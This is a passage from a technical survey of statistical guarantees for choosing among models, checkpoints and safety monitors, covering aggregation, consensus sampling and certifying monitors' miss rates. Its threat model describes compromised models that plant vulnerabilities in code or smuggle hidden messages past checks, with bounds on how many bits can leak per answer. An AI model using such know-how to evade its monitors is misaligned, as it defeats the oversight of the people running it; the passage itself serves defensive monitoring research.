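Minimizing only the first term would bring back the unrestricted search that fits noise, while minimizing only the second would put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest hold-out loss. For squared loss, the sum equals the weighted average loss minus half the variance of the forecasts, so it includes only half of a combination's apparent gain from averaging.

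Lecué and Rigollet proved a guarantee for i.i.d. data, a fixed list of candidates, bounded outcomes and forecasts, and any loss that is sufficiently curved and does not change too steeply. With equal prior weights, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

**risk of the aggregate ≤ risk of the oracle + β × (ln M + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n**

The constant β depends on the loss. For squared loss and forecasts between 0 and 1, their conditions require β to be slightly above 80. The table compares the resulting bound with the basic bound for the hold-out winner, using 20 candidates and δ = 0.05.

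| Hold-out items | Bound for the hold-out winner | Bound for Q-aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |

Q-aggregation has the better guarantee only above roughly 39,000 items. The constant in its bound comes from the method of proof and probably makes the bound larger than the real excess risk, so Q-aggregation may well do better in practice on smaller sets. But a team with 1,000 labelled transcripts cannot cite the theorem as evidence of that.

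### What changes when the problem stays fixed

The worst-case bounds allow the problem to change with the sample size n, so that the candidates become harder to separate as n grows. In practice, a team has one list of monitors and one distribution. Høgsgaard and colleagues studied how the same methods behave when both stay fixed and only n increases.

Choosing the hold-out winner looks much better when the best candidate is well ahead of the rest. With M candidates, n hold-out items and a gap in risk of Δ between the best candidate and the next best, the winner has zero excess risk with probability at least 1 − M·exp(−Δ²n/8). With 20 candidates, 10,000 items and a gap of 0.1, the chance of a wrong choice is below 0.0001. With a gap of 0.02, the bound on that chance exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls exponentially as n grows, but a team with close candidates may never have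 enough data to benefit.

The star estimator does not achieve this exponential rate. In one example, the outcomes are fair coin tosses, one monitor always forecasts 0.5, and the other makes confident forecasts unrelated to the outcome. Random noise often makes a small share of the second monitor look useful, so the star estimator includes some of it in the mix. Its expected excess risk is exactly 1/(8n). With 10,000 items, that is 0.0000125, which is too small to matter in most applications.

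For any finite list of candidates, Q-aggregation with equal prior weights has the fast worst-case rate, and for a fixed problem its probability of having any excess risk falls exponentially. No other method the paper compared has both properties. Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that for infinite lists, some problems force a trade-off between the two.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, used aggregation to choose among linear models trained on plentiful data from one population when there are only a few labels from another. With M models and n labels, their procedure can exploit a gap between candidates of order (log M)/n, while ordinary cross-validation may need a gap of order 1/√n. For two models and 1,000 labels, these gaps are about 0.001 and 0.03, ignoring constants. They also proved that when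 the gap is below the smaller threshold, no algorithm can reliably get closer to the better model's performance than the gap itself.

### Mixing models that generate text or code

The simplest way to combine models that generate outputs is a mixture that picks one model at random for each prompt. Its risk is the average of the members' risks, with no variance term to subtract. If one of five models produces unsafe output half the time, the mixture does so at least 10% of the time, even if the other four never do.

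Choosing a safe model would be better, but the team may not know which models are safe. A model could hide messages in ordinary-looking images or plant vulnerabilities in long programs, and in some cases inspecting the output provably cannot reveal this. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that returns only outputs that several models could plausibly have produced, without requiring anyone to recognise unsafe output or identify the safe models.

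The team has k models and chooses a number s, the number of models it is prepared to assume are safe. It also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Ask all k models how likely they were to generate that exact output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k answers.

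If no round produces an accepted output, the procedure *abstains*, meaning that it returns no answer.

Suppose k = 5 and s = 3. The five models give an ordinary short answer probabilities of 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. The three lowest average 0.009 and all five average 0.010, so the procedure accepts the answer 90% of the time. Now suppose a compromised model gives an unsafe answer a probability of 0.5, while the other four each give it 0.00001. The three lowest average 0.00001 and all five average about 0.1, so the procedure accepts this answer about one time in 10,000.

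### Why the risk stays close to that of the safest models

The proof starts with the chance that one round generates and accepts a given output, y. The procedure generates y with probability equal to the average of all k models' probabilities for y, then accepts it with probability equal to the ratio in step 3. Multiplying the two cancels the average over all k models, leaving the average of the s lowest probabilities.

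Take the s models with the lowest risk on this prompt. Their average probability for y cannot be lower than the average of the s lowest probabilities for y. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance of returning an unsafe output in one round is at most the average risk of those s models. By the union bound over R rounds,

**P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models**

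The argument works for any definition of "unsafe", and the compromised models may behave in any way at all.

A single round returns an output with probability Z, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the candidates assign to that output. The procedure abstains if all R rounds return nothing, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

Suppose there are R = 10 rounds, the chance of producing an output in each round is Z = 0.3, and the safest models have an average risk of 0.0001. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most 0.001, and the chance of abstaining is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Kalai and colleagues' exact formula for the output distribution gives a tighter limit of about 0.0003 on the chance of an unsafe output, because a later round matters only if all the earlier ones failed to produce an output. They also proved that any procedure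 that abstains less often must, in the worst case, have a risk that is a larger multiple of the safe models' risk.

By the same reasoning, a compromised model can smuggle out at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits when R = 10. A hidden message of 67 bits would need at least 20 answers. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so leakage can build up over a long conversation.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which encoded a fictitious card number in every image. A plain mixture would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. They acknowledge that the test was easy. The two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the compromised source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made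 it easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

### What consensus sampling requires

The safe models must *overlap*, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Two harmless models that punctuate differently can give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. If Z is 0.001 instead of 0.3, ten rounds end in abstention 99% of the time. Reducing abstention to 3% would take about 3,500 rounds, which would raise the limit on the risk to almost 0.1, nearly 1,000 times the safe models' risk.

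Combining candidates suits short, constrained answers better than longer ones. For a yes-or-no question, two models overlap exactly as much as they agree. Kalai and colleagues also suggest ways to create overlap in longer outputs, but leave this mostly to future work. For example, large models could write short hints from which a small, more trusted model writes the answer.

The method also needs exact output probabilities from every model, and commercial providers often restrict access to them. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applied a related rule one token at a time to stop a model from picking up hidden traits when it trains on other models' outputs. One provider returned only the most likely tokens and limited requests per minute. The procedure had to abstain where the models' truncated lists had no continuation in common.

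Finally, most of the models must be free of the failure. Suppose three of five models have a flaw that makes them unsafe half the time on a certain prompt, while the other two have a risk of 0.0001. The safest three include one flawed model, so their average risk is about 17%, and with R = 10 the bound is above 100%. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat safety training and often work on many models at once. The correlated errors of accurate models are also a reason for caution, although those errors are wrong answers to test questions, not unsafe outputs.

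### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Its alternative, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, always returns an answer. It records every rejected output and its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s of the outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, then returns the one with the largest total probability under the k − s models that assign it the highest probabilities.

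This adds a second term to the risk bound:

**P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback answer**

In the earlier example, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.028 times the fallback's risk. If the fallback answer is unsafe half the time, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.015. The paper treats the second term as negligible when R is large, but this requires enough overlap that abstention is already rare. With Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the procedure uses the fallback 99% of the time, so the guarantee is little better than the fallback's risk.

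The experiments used simulated probability distributions, with the safe ones based on three small language models and the unsafe ones made by perturbing them. When fewer than half of the models were unsafe, Reliable Consensus Sampling returned a response from a safe model in 82.9% of runs, compared with 20.4% for consensus sampling. Consensus sampling scored lower mainly because it abstained in 71.8% of runs, and abstentions counted as failures. It returned a response from an unsafe model in 7.8% of runs, compared with 17.1% for Reliable Consensus Sampling. When the unsafe models colluded, these rates rose to 15.6% for consensus sampling and 32.1% for Reliable Consensus Sampling.

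These rates don't measure actual harm, because an unsafe model can produce a harmless response. But they suggest that the new method gains most of its usefulness by answering when the original would have declined. That is a poor tradeoff for a coding agent whose team can send unanswered requests to a human engineer.

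## Does choosing a checkpoint on validation data beat keeping the last one?

The coding team cannot average its 20 checkpoints, so it has to keep one. Keeping the last one requires no validation data. An oracle inequality limits how far a checkpoint chosen on validation data can fall short of the best one, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen checkpoint will beat the last one. Researchers found in 2026 that choosing a checkpoint on several hundred validation questions gave about the same average accuracy as keeping the last one.

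### Sixty runs and three signals

Chang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning runs produced the 3.5-point spread quoted earlier, ran the test. Their main analysis covers 60 runs on mathematics problems, using open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The runs fall into 19 configurations (combinations of model, training method, dataset and run length), and runs in the same configuration differ only in random seed.

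For each finished run, they chose a checkpoint using 32, 64, 128, 256 or all of about 310 validation examples. They measured its accuracy on separate test questions (1,319 for grade-school problems and 500 for harder ones). They repeated each choice with 200 random orderings of the validation examples, so the results do not depend on which examples came first.

They compared three signals for making the choice:

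- *Generated accuracy* is the share of validation questions that the checkpoint answers correctly.
- *Checkpoint agreement* is how often the checkpoint gives the most common answer among all checkpoints of the run. It needs questions but no correct answers.
- *Validation loss* is the average negative log-probability that the checkpoint assigns to each token of a reference answer.

The table gives the differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals that Chang and colleagues obtained by resampling whole configurations.

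| Signal | Full validation set vs. 32 examples | Vs. choosing by validation loss | Vs. keeping the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.32 (+0.10 to +0.56) | +0.71 (+0.25 to +1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (+0.11 to +0.50) | +0.85 (+0.36 to +1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to +0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

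Choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy worked better than choosing by validation loss, and more data helped, but this method did not beat keeping the last checkpoint. With 32 examples, the checkpoint with the best generated accuracy was on average 0.31 points worse than the last one, though the interval just includes zero. With the full set, the two were level.

An interval from −0.33 to +0.35 makes a large average gain unlikely in configurations like these, though it doesn't prove that the two rules are equally good. Choosing by generated accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 configurations and lost to it in 10, so the average combines gains and losses.

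Chang and colleagues repeated the test on common-sense questions, fixing the protocol before they trained 12 new runs. They used up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. Choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy gave results 0.87 points better (+0.55 to +1.32) with 1,024 validation questions than with 32. With 1,024 questions, this method beat choosing by validation loss by 1.05 points (+0.47 to +1.39), but beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.09 points (−0.06 to +0.22). In a third analysis, with 1,024 distinct grade-school mathematics questions, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points (−0.36 to +1.34), so a useful improvement remains possible. Both follow-ups covered only four configurations.

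The last checkpoint may have done well partly because all the main runs gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports that when the learning rate was held constant at three times its best value, runs ended with a validation loss 1.7 to 5.0 above that of their best checkpoint. Keeping the last checkpoint of such a run would be a serious mistake, and even a small validation set would reveal it.

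### Why the visible best checkpoint may not be real

For 11 checkpoints and 305 independent questions, the basic bound is about 20 points, and even a less cautious calculation is discouraging. If exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 10% of questions, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. That margin is as large as the median gap between the best and worst checkpoints of a run, and the gap between the best and second best is usually much smaller.

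The spread is partly noise. If 11 checkpoints were equally good and each pair differed on 10% of questions, the highest score would still be about 2.0 points above the lowest on 1,319 test questions, or 3.2 points on 500.

Chang and colleagues split each run's test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The picked checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points (+0.92 to +1.80) on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points (−0.22 to +0.34) on the other half. Nearly all of the apparent advantage came from scoring the checkpoint on the same questions used to pick it, even though each half had between 250 and 2,000 questions.

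Peak scores are more inflated on smaller validation sets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of problems in reinforcement-learning runs, reports that peaks on a 36-question set shrank by 7 to 11 points when the team evaluated 500 samples. The team had been choosing between neighbouring checkpoints based on gaps smaller than the noise. However, one version of the training method remained the best of its family on the larger set, so a small set can still identify some real differences.

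Averaging can reduce this noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports an experiment that used small models to predict which larger models would do better. Averaging scores over several checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, raised the share of correct predictions by 2.4% on average across 30 tasks. The experiment compared different models, not checkpoints of one run, but a team could similarly distrust a checkpoint's high score if the checkpoints just before and after it all scored low.

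### When the signal measures the wrong thing

In the mathematics runs, more validation data did not make up for loss being a poor signal. With 32 examples, choosing a checkpoint by loss was 0.75 points worse than keeping the last one. With about 310, it was still 0.70 points worse.

Loss can rise even as accuracy improves, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose a checkpoint answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on seven of them and 0.4 on the other three, so its accuracy is 70% and its average loss is 0.63. After more training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. Accuracy rises to 80%, but average loss also rises, to 0.96, because each confident error adds 4.6 to the total loss.

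Loss can also be a poor guide to an agent's task success because developers usually compute it on a teacher's transcripts, while an agent at work has to continue from its own earlier actions, including its mistakes. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, loss was lowest far too early in almost every run, and choosing by loss would have reduced task success by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured the reductions on the same questions they used to find the best checkpoint.

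*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a similar case. Validation loss was lowest near step 600 in three training runs, but two of those runs had their best task accuracy at step 1,396. The researchers could run the full agent tests on only four checkpoints per run, so accuracy may have peaked at a checkpoint they didn't test.

O'Neill and colleagues found that loss can be a good guide under other conditions. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models with various learning rates and batch sizes, then had another language model grade the results on customers' tasks. With the base model, dataset and tuning method fixed, lower loss went with higher quality, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88 (−1 would be a perfect match). But they compared separate runs, each a single pass through the data, rather than successive checkpoints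 of one run. Their training examples had also been revised repeatedly until they passed the same kind of evaluation, which probably strengthened the correlation. In two groups of runs with very similar losses, the correlation was close to zero, and checkpoints from one run can have losses just as similar.

How well a validation signal works also depends on whether it decides when training stops. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and larger ones on two image datasets. No signal was best in every setting. When they chose a checkpoint after training had finished, the target metric, such as accuracy, was often as good as a validation loss or better. When they stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement, using the target metric could leave a larger shortfall. This is probably because accuracy changes in jumps and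 can stay flat for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, so training stops before it produces the better checkpoints.

Even task accuracy can be the wrong signal if the checkpoint will be trained further. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best single-attempt accuracy had trained for 5.8 epochs. After reinforcement learning, however, the share of problems solved within ten attempts was 9 percentage points higher for a checkpoint from 1.9 epochs than for the 5.8-epoch one. The longer fine-tuning had made the model's outputs less varied, which left less for reinforcement learning to explore.

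*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft engineers, acknowledges that offline benchmarks do not perfectly predict results with users. The engineers therefore also ran controlled online experiments, which measured outcomes such as how many suggestions users dismissed.

### Overtuning

Developers also use validation data to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings of a training procedure, such as its learning rate. A long search can end with a worse model than one it found earlier. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call the configuration with the best validation score so far the *incumbent*. They define *overtuning* as the current incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far.

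Suppose the first configuration in a search has a true error of 12%. A second scores better on validation data and has a true error of 9%. A third scores better still, so the search selects it, but its true error is 10%. The overtuning is 1 point. The *relative* overtuning is one third, because the search lost 1 of the 3 points it had gained. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the search ended with a higher true error than it started with.

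Validation scores can be optimistic without overtuning, because the ranking would not change if every score were too good by the same amount. Overtuning can also be smaller than the excess risk. A fourth configuration with a true error of 8% would raise the excess risk to 2 points, but it would not affect the overtuning if it never had the best validation score.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning that keeping the first configuration would have been better. These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result, because dividing by a tiny gain makes the ratio unstable. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs. The researchers estimated true error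 on finite test sets, so some of the smaller cases may be noise.

In an analysis of 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, the odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 data points than with 500. Repeated cross-validation lowered the odds by about 38% compared with a single hold-out set. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off, and flexible models overtuned more than a simple linear one. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also keep the search from finding better configurations.

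*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports on 36,000 trained models and finds that tuning directly on the test set gives a significant unfair advantage on every benchmark. The advantage was small compared with the variation from splitting the data differently.

### A rule for reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Performance can vary sharply between nearby checkpoints, so keeping the last one looks riskier. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a rule that needs no validation set. It scores each checkpoint from the training log:

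1. Take the questions from the 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. Rank them by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability per token of its answers.
3. Average the rewards on the most uncertain 3% to 10%, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

The idea is that success on the hardest questions is a better sign of general ability than success on routine ones. But the score can depend on very few questions. With eight questions per step, 100 steps contain 800 questions, and 3% of those is 24.

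Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on three models of up to 1 billion parameters, with three training sets, four mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds. The rule was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. Averaged over all 36, the checkpoints it chose scored about 1.2 points higher than the last checkpoints. Checkpoints chosen by reward on a validation set scored about a quarter of a point lower than the last ones.

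The gains are less convincing when split by benchmark. The largest average gain, 2.8 points, came from a competition with only 50 problems, where one more correct answer is worth 2 points. The next largest, 1.5 points, came from MATH-500, which the researchers had also used to choose the percentage of questions to keep. On the other two benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.2 points.

The rule has no theoretical guarantee. The hold-out bounds do not cover it because each checkpoint's score comes from a different set of questions, answered by slightly earlier versions of the model. The model may also have already trained on those questions, since 1,000 steps of eight questions make four passes through the smallest training set. A learner's scores during training can support a guarantee under stricter conditions, where each example is new and is scored before the learner trains on it.

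## What can be certified when the candidates are monitors?

The coding team also has to choose a monitor, and a selection method that works for checkpoints can fail badly for monitors. A monitor's *miss rate* is the share of bad cases on which it raises no alarm, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases on which it raises one. Bad cases are usually rare, so a monitor's overall accuracy depends mostly on its false alarm rate.

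Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sabotage. A monitor that misses 5% of the sabotage and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest makes 1,004 errors, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A monitor that never raises an alarm makes 100 errors, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A selector that minimises total error would pick the silent monitor. The oracle inequality would still hold, because the silent monitor has the lower error rate.

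The share of sabotage among the transcripts that a monitor clears is no better as a criterion. The silent monitor clears every transcript and still scores well, because only 0.1% of them are sabotage. It is more sensible to limit the miss rate, then look for the monitor with the fewest false alarms within that limit.

### How many bad cases does it take?

The miss rate is an average over bad cases, so the precision of its estimate depends on the number of labelled bad cases, not the size of the log. Suppose a monitor catches all n independent bad cases in a test. If its true miss rate were above 1%, the probability of this result would be below 0.99ⁿ, which drops under 5% at n = 299. A test with 299 bad cases and no misses therefore certifies a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The same guarantee requires 473 bad cases if the monitor misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

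Testing 20 monitors gives 20 chances for a poor one to pass by luck. The *Bonferroni correction*, which is the union bound applied to tests, reduces each monitor's allowed chance of passing wrongly from 5% to 0.25%. To be certified, a monitor must then catch all 597 bad cases in a test, but the same cases can be used to test all 20 monitors.

These counts use exact binomial probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality would require almost 15,000 bad cases to certify even one monitor with a perfect record. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows that for a small limit α, the exact calculation needs about 2α times as many cases as Hoeffding's inequality, so it helps most when the limit is strict.

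A good monitor can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would catch all 299 cases only 22% of the time.

Finding the bad cases takes the most work. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the team would have to review about 3 million transcripts to find 299 bad ones. The false alarm rate is much easier to certify because harmless transcripts are plentiful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold set on m safe cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false alarm rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.43 percentage points for 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05. The paper also notes that controlling false alarms does not by itself limit the miss rate.

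The bad cases must also be independent. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads a model's internal activations during fine-tuning to detect *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more broadly. On 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones.

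The test included 217 dangerous checkpoints, but they came from only 24 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. If only the runs count as independent, even a perfect record on all 24 would certify only that the miss rate is at most 11.7%, with 95% confidence. The measured 1.8% may be close to the true rate, but the test cannot certify it for new runs.

### Learn then Test, step by step

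*Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues' standard procedure for absolute guarantees, extends this kind of test to monitors that miss a few cases. Suppose the team has 400 independent bad cases and 20 candidates, each a monitor with a particular alarm threshold. It wants a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

1. **List the hypotheses.** Before looking at the test data, fix the 20 candidates. For each one, state the hypothesis that its miss rate is above 5%.
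2. **Compute a p-value for each.** This is the probability that a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 5% would miss as few of the 400 cases as the candidate did, or fewer.
3. **Correct for multiple tests.** With the Bonferroni correction, certify every candidate whose p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025.
4. **Choose among the certified candidates.** The team can pick the one with the fewest false alarms.

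The table shows invented results for four of the 20 candidates.

| Candidate | Misses out of 400 | p-value | Certified? | Measured false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, low threshold | 2 | below 0.0001 | Yes | 9% |
| Monitor A, high threshold | 7 | 0.0006 | Yes | 4% |
| Monitor B, low threshold | 8 | 0.0017 | Yes | 2.5% |
| Monitor B, high threshold | 10 | 0.0094 | No | 0.8% |

If these are the strongest four, the team picks monitor B with the low threshold. With probability at least 95% over the draw of the bad cases, every certified candidate has a true miss rate of at most 5%, so the team can pick any of them.

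The certified choice need not be close to the best candidate. Monitor B with the high threshold may have a true miss rate of 2.5%, well within the limit, and it raises less than a third as many false alarms as the chosen candidate. But a monitor with that miss rate will miss eight or fewer of 400 bad cases only about one time in three, so the procedure usually won't certify it. Learn then Test does not bound how many extra false alarms the team accepts as a result. With more bad cases to test on, good candidates would pass more often.

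*Fixed-sequence testing* can replace the Bonferroni correction when the team can order the candidates in advance from most to least likely to pass. The team tests each candidate in that order at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be certified only if the first one in the sequence that breaks the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the team had decided in advance to test only monitor B, from the low threshold to the high one, both thresholds would pass.

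The order of the tests matters because one early failure ends the procedure. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes this problem for a procedure that certifies medical answers on which language models agree. This procedure tests the error rate among the questions that pass a confidence threshold, starting with the highest threshold. Very few questions pass at first, so a single wrong answer can stop the procedure before it reaches lower thresholds it could have certified.

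*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) avoids some of these failures by skipping thresholds with too few cases to certify anything. Certifying a 5% limit with 90% confidence requires at least 45 cases, even if there are no errors. The problem is less severe for the miss rate, because the test at each threshold uses all 400 bad cases and the lowest threshold misses the fewest.

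Learn then Test can also enforce two limits at once. The team computes one p-value for the miss rate and one for the false alarm rate, then uses the larger. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for alarms on robots controlled by AI models. It limits false alarms and failures that the alarm does not catch early, then picks the certified threshold with the highest early detection rate.

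*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applied Learn then Test to a two-stage safety monitor. A low-compute classifier scores every input using the language model's internal activations, and a second classifier predicts when sending an input to a larger model would improve that score. When at most 35% of inputs could be sent to the larger model, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than sending the inputs the first classifier was least certain about.

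However, their main experiments certified the number of calls to the larger model, not safety performance. Their method can also certify a limit on the error rate, but the test sets contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs, so the certified limit would not carry over to a deployment where unsafe inputs are rare.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that takes less data. For one monitor with an adjustable threshold, the procedure picks the highest threshold at which

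**(misses + 1) / (number of bad cases + 1) ≤ α**

With 400 bad cases and a 5% limit, it allows 19 misses.

This works if the 400 old bad cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the 401. At a threshold where at most 20 of the 401 are misses, the chance that the new case is one of them is at most 20/401, just under 5%. The team does not know whether the monitor will miss the new case, so the formula counts it as a miss and allows only 19 misses among the old ones.

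The guarantee is that the miss rate is at most 5% on average over possible *calibration sets*, the datasets used to set the threshold. In this example, if the monitor's scores have no ties, the true miss rate can exceed 5% for up to 47% of calibration sets. The excess is usually small, since the standard deviation of the true miss rate is about 1.1 percentage points.

| Method, with a 5% limit | Most misses allowed out of 400 | Guarantee |
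|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test, 20 candidates with Bonferroni | 8 | With 95% probability, all certified candidates are within the limit |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 12 | Same |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | The average miss rate over calibration sets is within the limit |
| Accepting any measured miss rate up to 5% | 20 | None |

An average guarantee suits a company that calibrates hundreds of separate monitors, because high and low miss rates will partly cancel out. But a team with one monitor has good reason to prefer Learn then Test.

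Conformal risk control also requires the loss to be *monotone*, meaning that it never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, but the share of alarms that are false may not. Choosing between different monitors is also a problem because they have no natural order from least to most cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the team sets.

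One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares applying this adjustment to each individual loss with applying it to the average loss. Adjusting individual losses preserves the guarantee but can make the threshold far too cautious unless the loss is already nearly monotone.

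*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with *stability*, a limit on how much the expected loss changes when one case is left out of the calibration data. If a reference procedure that also used the next case would have an expected loss of at most α − β, and leaving that case out adds at most β, then the actual procedure has an expected loss of at most α. The theorem does not require ordered options, so it can also cover a choice between monitors.

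Without further assumptions, the extension can weaken the guarantee substantially. Angelopoulos proves that for a general loss between 0 and 1 on a grid of thresholds, with one option that is always safe, the expected loss exceeds α by at most order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 i.i.d. cases and 20 thresholds, the bound on this excess is 6.9 percentage points, so a nominal 5% limit guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 11.9%.

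The bound is much better for *selective classification*, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The bound depends on how many places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is left out. If the largest move averages five places, the extra error with 1,000 cases and a 5% limit is about 1 percentage point. A team can estimate this movement by resampling its data, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate.

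### Alarms that can sound at any step

A monitor that waits until an agent has finished cannot prevent harm along the way. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that score an output after every step and raise an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and a miss is an unsafe sequence with no alarm.

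An alarm sounds exactly when the lowest score in a sequence is below the threshold, so each sequence counts as one case, however many steps it has. The researchers set the threshold either by conformal risk control or by a stricter method that keeps the risk within the limit with high probability.

They first tested the monitors on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step. Over 10 runs, both threshold methods kept false alarms within their limits. Two more complex monitors, based on sequential hypothesis tests, generally caught more wrong solutions but raised the alarm much later than the simple monitors, which did so about halfway through a solution. One of the complex monitors also exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%.

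The threshold could not make up for a poor score. With a false alarm limit near 30%, monitors that used the separate scoring model caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while monitors that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. A scoring model trained for a dataset of harmful text caught nearly all the harmful outputs in that dataset, while a general safety classifier caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the limit in both cases, so a team that checked only that guarantee would have missed the difference.

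Schirmer and colleagues also limited the miss rate directly, using only the unsafe sequences to set the threshold. The limit held, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially for Claude. A model that is usually right also provides few bad cases for calibration. At a 90% success rate, 1,000 problems yield about 100 wrong solutions. Even if the monitor catches all 100, they can certify only that its miss rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

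### Audits of the guarantees

All these guarantees require the calibration cases to resemble future ones. Zhou and Wang measured what happens when they don't, using detectors that clear a case when its risk score is low. They tried to limit the error rate among cleared cases rather than the miss rate, but that guarantee depends on the same assumption.

In the first tests, which used simulated data and 200 calibration cases, choosing a threshold because its measured error was below 5% broke the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. The methods with a valid guarantee never broke it, though they often certified nothing.

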